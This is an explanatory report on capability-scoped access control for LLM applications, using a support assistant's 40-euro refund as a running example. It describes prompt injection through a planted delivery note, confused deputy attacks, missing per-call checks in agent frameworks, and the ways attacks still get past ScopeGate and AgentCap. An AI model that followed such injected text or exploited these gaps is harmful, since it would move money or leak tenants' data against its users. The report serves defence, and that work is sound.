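# Capability-scoped design for LLM applications: access control for retrieval, memory, tools and caches

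## LLM applications, authority and capabilities

Capability-scoped design is a way of building software around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, in which each part of the software holds its own narrow permission. An LLM by itself only turns text into more text, but most companies that use one connect it to other things, such as a search engine over their documents, a long-term memory, tools that act on other systems, and caches that save earlier work. Each connection can disclose data or cause an action. Each permission therefore names one resource and the operations its holder may perform on it, and whoever granted the permission can revoke it. Ordinary program code checks every read and every action against these permissions, regardless of what the model writes.

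This report uses "capability" in an older sense that comes from operating systems. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in the 1960s for computers that many people shared. In most writing about AI, the word means something a model can do.

### One refund, from request to reply

A software firm runs one support assistant for two client companies, North and South. Each client is a tenant, meaning one of several customers or organisations whose data share the same system. Late one morning, Dana, who works at North, asks the assistant to refund order 1182 for 40 euros. At noon, North will withdraw Dana's access to its order archive.

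Dana's message first reaches ordinary application code, which uses the login to establish that the sender is Dana and that Dana belongs to North. The code may then check a semantic cache, which returns an old answer when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. The cache might answer a question about refund deadlines, but it can't issue a refund, so for a refund the code assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive for this response. The context starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far. Retrieval then searches an index that holds both North's and South's documents and adds relevant passages, in this case from North's refund policy and the record of order 1182. Memory adds notes from earlier sessions, which might include "Dana usually handles refunds up to 100 euros", a statement the model itself inferred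 and wrote down weeks ago.

The application sends all this to the model together with descriptions of the available tools. A prefix cache on the model's side may save some work by reusing stored internal computations when a prompt begins the same way as an earlier one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool call usually works. The model receives tool definitions and emits a structured call, the host software executes the call, and the result may influence what the model writes next. In Dana's case, the call names the refund tool, order 1182 and 40 euros. The host sends it to a payment service with a stored credential and adds the service's answer to the context. The model can then call another tool or write Dana a confirmation. This cycle is called the tool loop, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic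 Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define agentic computing as AI models working for a user by repeatedly calling tools. Once Dana has the reply, the application may save a summary of the exchange to memory and the reply to the cache. Copies of North's order data are then in two more places, and the change at noon will not reach them automatically.

Dana asked for the refund, the model composed the call, the host held the credential and the payment service received the request. Surapani and colleagues point out that these may all be different entities, whereas older access-control schemes assume a much closer link between the requester and whoever carries out the request. Their definition of a tool invocation includes reads as well as actions, which suits this example because a lookup in the wrong tenant's archive discloses data before any refund is paid.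 The number of tools connected to models is growing quickly. One count they cite found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

### Why the model cannot check permissions

The simplest way to keep North and South apart would be a line in the system prompt, such as "discuss North's orders only with North's staff". Models follow such lines most of the time. The problem is that instructions, conversation, retrieved passages, memories and tool results all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Providers tag each stretch to mark whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some tags more weight than others.

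Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how closely a model's internal representation of text follows those tags. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal states, using identical web text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they gave the model text that sounded like a user but was tagged as tool output. If the tags determined the representation, the classifiers should have scored the text almost entirely as tool output. For one model, they scored it as 88% user and 9% tool. This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest measured confusion to 70% at the highest.

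This is the mechanism behind prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. Suppose the buyer of order 1182 filled the delivery-note field with a sentence that reads like a request from Dana to refund several other orders too. Retrieving the record would bring the note into the model's context. The buyer can do this without an account with the assistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios, which its organisers designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. In the tool-use scenarios, the injections were in ordinary fields such as "message" or "review".

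Engineers fixed the same weakness in older systems by separating commands from data. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) gives the example of the telephone network, where callers could whistle control signals into the line until a redesign, standard by the 1980s, moved those signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it can never run the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for LLMs. A model has no separate channel for commands, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

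Training helps against ordinary injections, which worked at most 2% of the time on most models in one experiment by Ye and colleagues. But injected text in a style that the models associate with a trusted source worked between 56% and 70% of the time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that better training can close this gap. They argue that whether a flow of information is proper depends on the circumstances, and that an attacker can always write a context in which a forbidden flow looks proper. A defender who tightens the norms in response will start to block legitimate flows. The argument applies to any defence that judges a request by how it looks in context. It has much less force against a check that consults a record the attacker cannot write to, although such a check can also be too strict.

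In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found serious vulnerabilities in several widely used web and coding agents. They concluded that current agents do not isolate trusted data from untrusted data.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a model that gets permissions right 99% of the time isn't good enough, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and attackers who learn from their failures do better than chance. Classical security relies on components that behave the same way every time, such as a processor that will not run code from memory reserved for data. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) argues that agent frameworks instead rely on the model, their least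 trustworthy component, to gate authority.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that security engineers still cite for its design principles, gives two rules for doing the checking elsewhere. One is least privilege, which requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have misused it.

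Dana's refund requires permission to read one order record and one policy, and to pay back at most 40 euros on order 1182, once. A typical assistant holds a service account that can read every order of both tenants and refund any of them. One reason is convenience. Another, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, is that nobody knows in advance which permissions an agent will need. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare its permissions at installation, but an agent learns its task only when the user types it. Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs access to that page and its comment box, and to nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions.

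Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder conclude from it that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also conclude that designers should distrust any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone has to update that result whenever the authority changes. Every cache in an LLM application gains speed this way. If the assistant answers a question from North's archive at 11:50 and the semantic cache returns the same answer to Dana at 12:10, the system has relied on a check that is no longer valid.

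Least common mechanism, another principle on their list, matters here because any mechanism that several users share is a possible path for information between them. North and South share a search index, a memory store and two kinds of cache.

Christodorescu and colleagues matched 11 real attacks on AI agents to the long-standing security principles each one violated. A data theft through Microsoft Copilot violated both least privilege and complete mediation.

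### The confused deputy

Any program that works for several people can misuse power it legitimately has. This usually requires ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a building with no keys, where each door opens automatically for approved visitors. For example, a program opening a file on a Unix computer supplies a file name but no credential, and whether it succeeds depends on whose account it runs under. The assistant's service account works the same way. If the host passes on a call that names one of South's orders, the database opens the record because the account is allowed to read it.

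*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the classic story of how this goes wrong. The story, which Hardy calls nearly true, took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

1. A compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable code) sat in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they made the compiler write to a file called STAT in the same directory. For this they gave it a licence to write any file in SYSX.
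3. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information.
4. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which saw the licence and opened the file. Debugging output overwrote the bills.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use them. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people had a right to write there. It could refuse BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler for every new sensitive file. The engineers did add a way for a program to state whose authority it was using, which would have stopped this customer. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a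 file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular write.

A support assistant is in the same position and is more likely to go wrong. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the condition formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which (agent, target) is in R but (user, target) is not. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries, and the agent, which may open it, shows them. The same condition holds if Dana asks for South's orders and gets them.

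The buyer's delivery note is a harder case. Dana is allowed to refund other orders at North, so the pair (Dana, other order) is in R, and a host that carefully checks Dana's rights will still let the unwanted refunds through. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a confused deputy problem because untrusted content gains the authority of the human who started the task. David C goes further and calls an LLM "inherently confusable". Unlike a compiler, a model can't be repaired, so one can only limit the damage from its confusion, using safeguards that do not themselves run on an LLM. David C passes on the rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model reading the delivery note should therefore have only a buyer's privileges.

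### Capabilities and access-control lists

Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves that whoever presents it may access that object. The other main option they describe is the access-control list, which is attached to an object and lists everyone who may use it. The table shows who may do what in a small version of the support system, in which Lee is an employee of South.

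| | North's archive | South's archive | Order 1182 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | read | – | refund up to 40 euros |
| Lee | – | read | – |
| Assistant's service account | read | read | refund any amount |

In an access matrix, which has a row for each requester and a column for each resource, an access-control list is one column and a set of capabilities is one row. The list for North's archive names Dana and the service account, and the system checks the sender of each request against it. With capabilities, Dana's session holds two, "read North's archive" and "refund order 1182 up to 40 euros", and a request succeeds because it presents the right one.

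Since rows and columns hold the same entries, many people concluded that the two schemes are equivalent. Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth and argue that the table leaves out how the parts refer to one another. A list is stored with the resource and names the people who may use it. Those people must identify the resource some other way, such as by a file name or an order number, so the name is passed separately from the permission. Hardy's compiler received a name from the customer but used its own permission. Capabilities prevent this mismatch because whoever supplies the name also supplies the permission.

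They also observe that lists work best with names that seldom change, such as employee accounts. In every list system they knew of, all the programs that Dana runs count as "Dana". Capability systems can give each running program its own rights, and an LLM application can do the same for each request. The refund then runs with only two tickets, even if Dana has other permissions at North.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that access control and capabilities differ. They defined a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks a program when it writes to a location. Under capabilities, it checks when the program obtains the reference to the location. Access control allows every run that the capability rules permit, but it also allows some that they don't.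 For example, a program that only stores a reference it is not allowed to use will run under access control but halt under capabilities.

In the repaired version of Hardy's story, the compiler holds one capability for STAT, and the customer gives it another for the debugging file. A customer who cannot write to BILL has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler. The UT Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how to do this with ordinary Unix features, using a small launcher program that opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name.

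When Dana requests the refund, the application creates a capability, for instance as a signed token, and the host attaches it to whatever call the model proposes. If the delivery note persuades the model to propose a refund on order 2044, the call fails because the host has no capability for that order. If the assistant hands part of the job to a second agent, it can pass on a capability with the same or fewer rights, such as reading the order record without refunding it. Passing on fewer rights is called attenuation.

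Capabilities do not stop every attack. Rajani and colleagues show that they prevent attacks in which the attacker supplies the target, but not those in which the deputy already holds the right target and the attacker influences what goes into it. If Dana's ticket omits the 40-euro limit, a note that turns 40 into 400 succeeds with a valid capability. The researchers find that capabilities alone would suffice only under restrictions that rule out nearly all useful programs, and they propose tracking where each value came from. *DelegateGuard* (2026) finds a similar limit for LLM agents. Narrowing capabilities at each handover provably contains leaks to unapproved destinations, agents that widen their own grants, and the reuse of withdrawn permissions, but no check that ignores content and quantity can prevent a leak to a destination that is both approved and visible to outsiders. A capability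 that lets the assistant email the buyer about order 1182 does not restrict what the model writes in the email.

### Three old objections

Saltzer and Schroeder describe the problems with capabilities. Suppose Doe gives Smith a capability to read a file, then remembers that the file contains something confidential. Smith has stored a copy of the capability, and Doe cannot disable it without destroying the file. Smith can also make copies for other people without Doe's knowledge. To list everyone who can now read the file, Doe would have to search the whole system for copies of the capability.

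David Redell gave an early answer to the objection about withdrawal in 1974. He proposed handing out a capability for an intermediate object that leads to the real one and that the owner can destroy. Miller and colleagues show that destroying it also cuts off everyone to whom the recipient passed the capability, since they all depend on the same intermediate object. On copying, they answer that in most real capability systems a holder can pass a capability only to someone the holder already has a capability to reach. A designer can therefore keep a program from sharing its rights with another program by giving it no connection to that program. A well-known 1984 argument that capabilities cannot be contained assumed that programs can write a capability anywhere they can write data, which most capability systems forbid. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) find that the supposed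 proofs of impossibility consider only who holds access to what, and so leave out any control that an intermediary program can exercise.

Jerry Leichter did not accept this defence. He thought the paper "cheats a bit" by meeting each criticism with an extension to the model. Frantz (2015) quotes and partly answers his complaint in *Capability Myths Demolished*, a mailing-list reply named after the paper. The complaint is a little unfair about withdrawal, where the extension was already nearly thirty years old. But Leichter has a point, because a plain capability comes without an intermediary and someone has to build one.

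Miller and colleagues concede that both objections, about withdrawal and copying, are correct if a capability is like a key that anyone can duplicate and hand to anyone. Their defence covers systems in which the operating system or the programming language guards every reference. The tokens that web services exchange are much more like keys, because they are strings of characters that work for whoever presents them. Both objections therefore apply in full to an LLM application that issues such tokens. Its designer needs a live record to check each token against and some way to keep tokens out of text that the model could repeat.

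Lists are plainly better than capabilities for seeing who has access to what, because an administrator can read a list. This weakness of capabilities is not one of the three myths that the paper disputes. Saltzer and Schroeder report that most real systems combine the two, with lists for people to inspect and edit and capabilities underneath for speed. Hardy disagreed with this approach and wanted capabilities as the foundation, because he had seen some systems add them to older mechanisms and suffer the drawbacks of both. The builders of a support assistant seldom have that choice, because the order database and the payment service already have their own lists, but they can derive a short-lived capability from the list for each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also identify a drawback of the combination, which is that changing a list does not affect capabilities that running programs have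 already loaded. If North removes Dana from the list at noon, a task that began at 11:58 may continue to read the archive.

### A role, a tool list and a line in the prompt

Developers often treat other things as if they were capabilities. The role is the most defensible of these, because it is a real permission that ordinary code can enforce. Role-based access control, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, assigns permissions to roles, and Dana's role might be "refund clerk at North". But that role covers every refund at North for as long as Dana holds the job. It is therefore ambient authority, and an assistant that runs with it has all of that authority available while it reads the buyer's note. The application still needs the role to decide whether Dana may have a capability for order 1182.

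A list of tools shown to the model is a weaker control than a capability. Leaving out the refund tool makes a refund less likely, but including it doesn't specify which order can be refunded, whose money can be used or how much. Unless the host checks each call as it arrives, the list only affects which calls the model is likely to propose. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on confused deputies in agent frameworks, makes this distinction.

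An instruction in the system prompt is the weakest control. "Never refund more than 40 euros" is worth including because it prevents accidental errors, but the model reads it in the same stream of text as the buyer's note, and the limit holds only when the model follows it. A developer can distinguish such an instruction from a capability by assuming that the model has proposed the worst call it could, such as a refund of 4,000 euros on one of South's orders, and checking which line of code blocks it.

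## Checking each tool call outside the model

Several widely used agent frameworks don't block such a refund unless the developer adds code to do so. They control which tools the model can call, but they don't check whether Dana may make this call with this order number and amount.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, David Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, calls the missing check per-call authorisation. Frameworks do have schemas, which describe the form a tool's arguments must take. A schema can reject the word "forty" where the refund tool needs a number, but it accepts both 40 and 4,000.

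A permission for one step doesn't extend to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example that access to a document need not include permission to send it anywhere. If the assistant reads order 1182, it needs a separate permission to send the order to an outside fraud-checking service.

### Three frameworks and their defaults

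In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of three sets of public code: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The first two are libraries for building LLM applications, and the third connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of the three had a default step that checks the concrete argument values after the model emits a call and refuses the call if the check fails.

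LangChain looks up the tool name from the model's output in a table of registered tools, usually validates the form of the input, and runs the tool with the arguments the model wrote. Developers can attach callbacks, but these only observe calls and cannot reliably veto them. LlamaIndex works similarly, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it reports this to the model without raising a security event. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions and can use a restricted key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and payment reference as the model supplied them. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may do further checks.

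To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prewritten model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system, and the account changed. Because the output was prewritten, this tested only the framework. A separate test of 27 models measured how often they proposed such calls when an injection presented the dangerous action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 19%. These averages come from one author's test cases and have no confidence intervals, and both groups had outliers. They still matter for a support assistant because a company with thousands of routine requests has a reason to choose a cheap model.

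*Delegation Without Trust* reached the same conclusion about LangGraph in August 2026 using a different method. Its authors ran the framework with a scripted agent and saw forbidden calls execute. They also inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and found no built-in confinement in either framework. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules were somewhat better because they tie each token to one server. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, but the finding is fairly solid because an independent audit agrees with it.

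LangChain offers an add-on that pauses the agent so that a person can review its tool calls. Applications that don't install it get no review. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation, the add-on currently pauses once for all the calls in a model's turn, and the company plans to make a separate pause for each call the default in its next major release.

### ScopeGate's five stages

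Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy is ScopeGate, a policy gate that receives the tool's name, its arguments and some trusted context, and returns either "allow" or "deny". No language model takes part in the decision, which has five stages:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorisation.** Each restricted argument must be on a list of permitted values, such as known payout accounts.
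3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, the application must supply a key that identifies the request, so that repeating the call doesn't pay twice.
5. **Default deny.** The gate allows only calls that pass every earlier stage, and any error counts as a refusal.

Suppose the policy permits refunds of up to 40 euros on order 1182. If the buyer's delivery note leads the model to request a refund on order 2044, the call fails at stage 2. A request to refund 400 euros on order 1182 fails at stage 3.

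The third stage is worded oddly because of a bug in an early prototype, which refused any amount greater than the ceiling. Greater-than and less-than comparisons with the special value NaN ("not a number") are always false, so the prototype accepted NaN as an amount. The corrected gate requires the amount to be within the range, so it rejects NaN.

A suite of 48 hand-written attempts to evade the gate exposed the bug, and the corrected version refused all 48. Mellafe Zuvic then had a model, GLM-5.2, attack the gate for 40 rounds, giving it the reason for each refusal. The gate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model produced and allowed its two harmless ones; the other nine attempts were malformed. In a further test, the gate allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small numbers, but letting the attacker learn from refusals is a better test than using a fixed list.

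ScopeGate's policy must stay fixed for the whole conversation, and no part of it may come from a model's output, even indirectly or during preparation. Otherwise an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the list used to check it. A fixed list suits payout accounts, which seldom change, but it is awkward for refunds, because the list of permitted orders would have to change whenever Dana mentioned another one.

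### A signed token for each call

In *AGENTCAP* (November 2026), Suresh and Gao instead create a new permission for each call. Their AgentCap system puts a wrapper between the agent and its tools. When the model proposes a call, the wrapper sends it to a policy engine, which either refuses it or issues a short-lived signed token. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

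The token has thirteen fields. For Dana's refund they might look like this:

| Field | Value for Dana's refund |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | T-501 |
| Agent | North's support assistant |
| Action | write |
| Resource | north/refunds |
| Declared intent | refund_order |
| Session | Dana's current session |
| Trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 11:52:00 |
| Expiry | 11:52:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
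| Prerequisites | read_order |
| Exclusion groups | financial_write |
| Audit record | A-9310 |

The policy engine issues the token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is not sandboxed, meaning that AgentCap has not cut it off after suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested capability exists in the catalogue.
3. Protected arguments have acceptable provenance.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
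5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for every prerequisite in the same session.
7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with others that the agent holds in the session.

The model declares the intent, so a hijacked model can declare any purpose the policy accepts. Suresh and Gao use the declaration to stop a token issued for one purpose from being used for another, not as evidence of good behaviour.

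The gateway checks the token's signature, which shows that the policy engine issued the token and that nobody has altered it. It then checks that the token has not expired or been revoked and has some of its call budget left. It also compares the token's agent, action and resource with those in the request. The policy engine examines the order number and amount before it issues the token, but none of the token's thirteen fields holds them, so the design relies on the wrapper to forward the same arguments afterwards.

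### Dana's refund as a policy entry

AgentCap's policies consist of short blocks, and the published example covers sending money from a bank account. The same format can describe the refund:

```
grant refund_order {
  action: write
  resource: "north/refunds"
  intent: [refund_order]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_order]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [financial_write]
  bound_params: [order_id, amount]
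}
```

The `requires` line makes the assistant get permission to read the order before it can refund anything. The token lasts 30 seconds (`ttl`, time to live) and covers one call. The last line protects the order number and the amount. AgentCap tracks which values came from trusted sources, such as the user's request, and which came from fields that the policy marks as untrusted. It rejects a protected argument that only untrusted text supports. A companion entry for `read_order` would mark the delivery note as untrusted.

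When Dana writes "refund order 1182 for 40 euros", both values come from a trusted source, and the engine issues the token. If the delivery note contains a request to refund order 2044, the model may propose that call with an acceptable intent. But 2044 appears only in the note, so the third condition fails and the payment service never receives the call. A refund of 400 euros fails for the same reason if 400 appears only in the note.

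This permission doesn't quite match Dana's request. AgentCap's published grammar can't set a maximum amount, and `budget` counts calls, not euros. If Dana had written "refund 40 of the 90 euros the customer paid", a call for 90 would pass, because 90 also appears in trusted text. ScopeGate's money ceiling would catch it. The seven conditions also don't stop the assistant from getting a second token and paying the same refund again. ScopeGate's idempotency key is meant to prevent that. An application that moves money would benefit from both kinds of check.

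The trust score creates a different problem because it can block legitimate calls. It starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, so one refused call lowers it to 0.56. This entry and the published banking example both require 0.8. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so returning to 0.8 takes 79 normal outcomes. A buyer whose note provokes a single refused call can therefore block Dana's refund, though the buyer can't steal one. Suresh and Gao tried 23 trust settings and report that none blocked a legitimate request. But some of those settings started at 0.6 or 0.7, so the request they used can't have required 0.8.

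### Passing on a narrower permission

Suppose the assistant hands the payment to a second agent that handles only billing. AgentCap lets it pass on a token within the same session, provided that the policy allows this kind of agent to delegate to that one. If the parent token has action *a*, resource *r*, budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child's values (marked with a prime) must satisfy

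a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

At each handover, the action and resource stay the same, and the budget and lifetime cannot increase. The depth must fall, which guarantees that the chain ends. A token with a depth of 3 allows at most three further handovers. The gateway checks each link back to the original token, including whether anyone has revoked it.

This is a restricted form of attenuation. The assistant can shorten how long the billing agent's permission lasts, but it can't narrow permission for all of North's refunds to order 1182 alone, because the resource must stay the same. The policy engine has to set that narrower limit when it issues the first token.

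An older design has no such restriction. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, described a token whose holder can add any condition to it without contacting the issuer. The method uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work back from the code to the key. Suppose North's order service has a secret key K and creates a token for the assistant:

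```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 501")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "tenant = north")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order = 1182")
```

The assistant receives the three messages and the final code, s2, which serves as the token's signature. To let another agent read the order but not refund it, the assistant adds a condition and uses s2 as the key for the next code:

```
s3 = HMAC(s2, "operation = read")
```

It passes on the four messages and s3, but not s2. The second agent can add further conditions in the same way. It can't remove "operation = read", because that would require s2, which it can't recover from s3. When the token comes back with a request, the order service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with the signature. It then checks that the request meets every condition.

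The drawback is that only a service that knows K can verify the token. A later design called Biscuit uses public-key signatures, which anyone can verify, but its tokens are larger and slower to process. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons for handovers between AI agents because they are smaller and faster than Biscuit tokens. In its measurements, narrowing a token was about 30 times faster than with OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a common web standard that needs a network request to a central identity service at each handover. Services in *CAPMAS* still contact the identity service to verify a token, so only the handovers are faster. The paper also notes that macaroons guarantee only that permissions never grow. If the first token is too broad and nobody narrows it, every agent in the chain has more access than it needs.

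A macaroon also works for whoever presents it, unless one of its conditions ties it to a particular holder. In *Delegation Without Trust*, a broker issues each narrower token and binds it to the receiving agent's identity, so a thief needs that identity as well as the token. The drawback is that agents can't narrow a token without the issuer. Across 2,000 simulated handovers, a hijacked agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on one broad credential. The ratio means little, because 8,100 is just the number of actions in the simulated environment. The useful result is that the hijacked agent's reach depended on its task and would not grow with the system.

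### Results on two benchmarks

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two standard sets of prompt-injection attacks. One of them, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates workplaces with email, Slack messages, travel bookings and a bank. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but a text the agent reads contains an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attack did. The designers chose code because an injection could also hijack a language model acting as the judge. The version Suresh and Gao used has 97 tasks without attacks and 949 with them.

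*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 tests. In 30 of the instructions, the attacker tries to cause immediate harm, such as a money transfer or an unlocked front door. In the other 32, the agent must fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. These tests are simpler than AgentDojo's because they start with the poisoned text already fetched and measure only what the agent does next.

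The table shows the results with and without AgentCap. "Tasks solved" is the share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with | Tasks solved, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
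| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

The drops in attack success are large, but the effect on ordinary work varies more. When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the reductions were 11.7 and 5.9 points. In a support system, these lost tasks would include legitimate refunds that didn't go through.

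Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so small differences, such as GPT-4o's gain of about one point in tasks solved under attack, may be chance. A result of zero in 949 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%. These trials reuse the same tasks and goals in different pairs, so they are not independent and the uncertainty is larger.

The models tested are another limitation. GPT-4o was already in AgentDojo's original tests in June 2024. OpenAI released GPT‑5.4 on 5 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.4*), eight months before the AgentCap paper appeared. Suresh and Gao ran GPT‑5.4 with its reasoning switched off. A newer model might propose fewer bad calls, or it might find more inventive ways to follow injected instructions.

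Suresh and Gao used AgentDojo to compare AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system that also checks calls with ordinary code. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, and any change that widens the agent's privileges needs approval. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of the tasks without attacks and 59.64% of those under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. Suresh and Gao also report that fewer attacks succeeded against AgentCap. They say Progent completed fewer tasks because it tends to restrict arguments to values predicted from the task, which blocks legitimate calls with other values.

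But Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies themselves after reading the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before the tests, while Progent's model wrote its rules as each task arrived. The comparison therefore measures the value of both careful human preparation and AgentCap's design. A company deploying a support assistant can write policies for refunds, but it can't read all its customers' requests in advance.

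Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that researchers have tested defences outside the model mostly against fixed sets of attacks. Twelve earlier defences, which worked on or inside the model, also looked strong in such tests, but most failed more than 90% of the time when attackers adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent had reduced the success of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but it was one hand-written attack on one weak model. AgentCap's benchmark results come from fixed attacks, so they don't show how it would fare against someone who had read its policy.

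Issuing and verifying a token adds only about 0.15 milliseconds to a call (a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue and 79.9 to verify), while the model usually needs hundreds of milliseconds or more. Short lifetimes and call limits alone give little protection. In one controlled scenario, a version of the system that checked only those two things allowed eight calls before reaching its call limit, while the full system blocked all three malicious calls and completed the legitimate work.

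### What still got through

With AgentCap in place, about 48 AgentDojo attacks and about 91 InjecAgent attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o. Suresh and Gao sort these attacks into three groups.

Some attacks target only the text of the answer. The delivery note might cause the assistant to tell Dana that the refund deadline has passed, or to give her a fraudster's phone number as the payment service's helpline. The model calls no tool, so the gateway has nothing to check.

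In other cases, the attacker chose an argument that the policy did not protect. For example, the refund tool might have an optional field for the receiving account, and Dana's policy entry might protect only the order number and the amount. A note that supplies the attacker's account number would then redirect a valid 40-euro refund on the right order.

In the remaining attacks, the attacker's value reached a protected argument through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. If the order record also has a gift message, and the policy marks only the delivery note as untrusted, an order number in the gift message passes the check. AgentCap refuses any tool that its catalogue doesn't list, but it evidently treats unlabelled fields as trusted. Treating them as untrusted would close this gap, but AgentCap would then refuse more legitimate calls until someone had labelled every field that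 the tools return.

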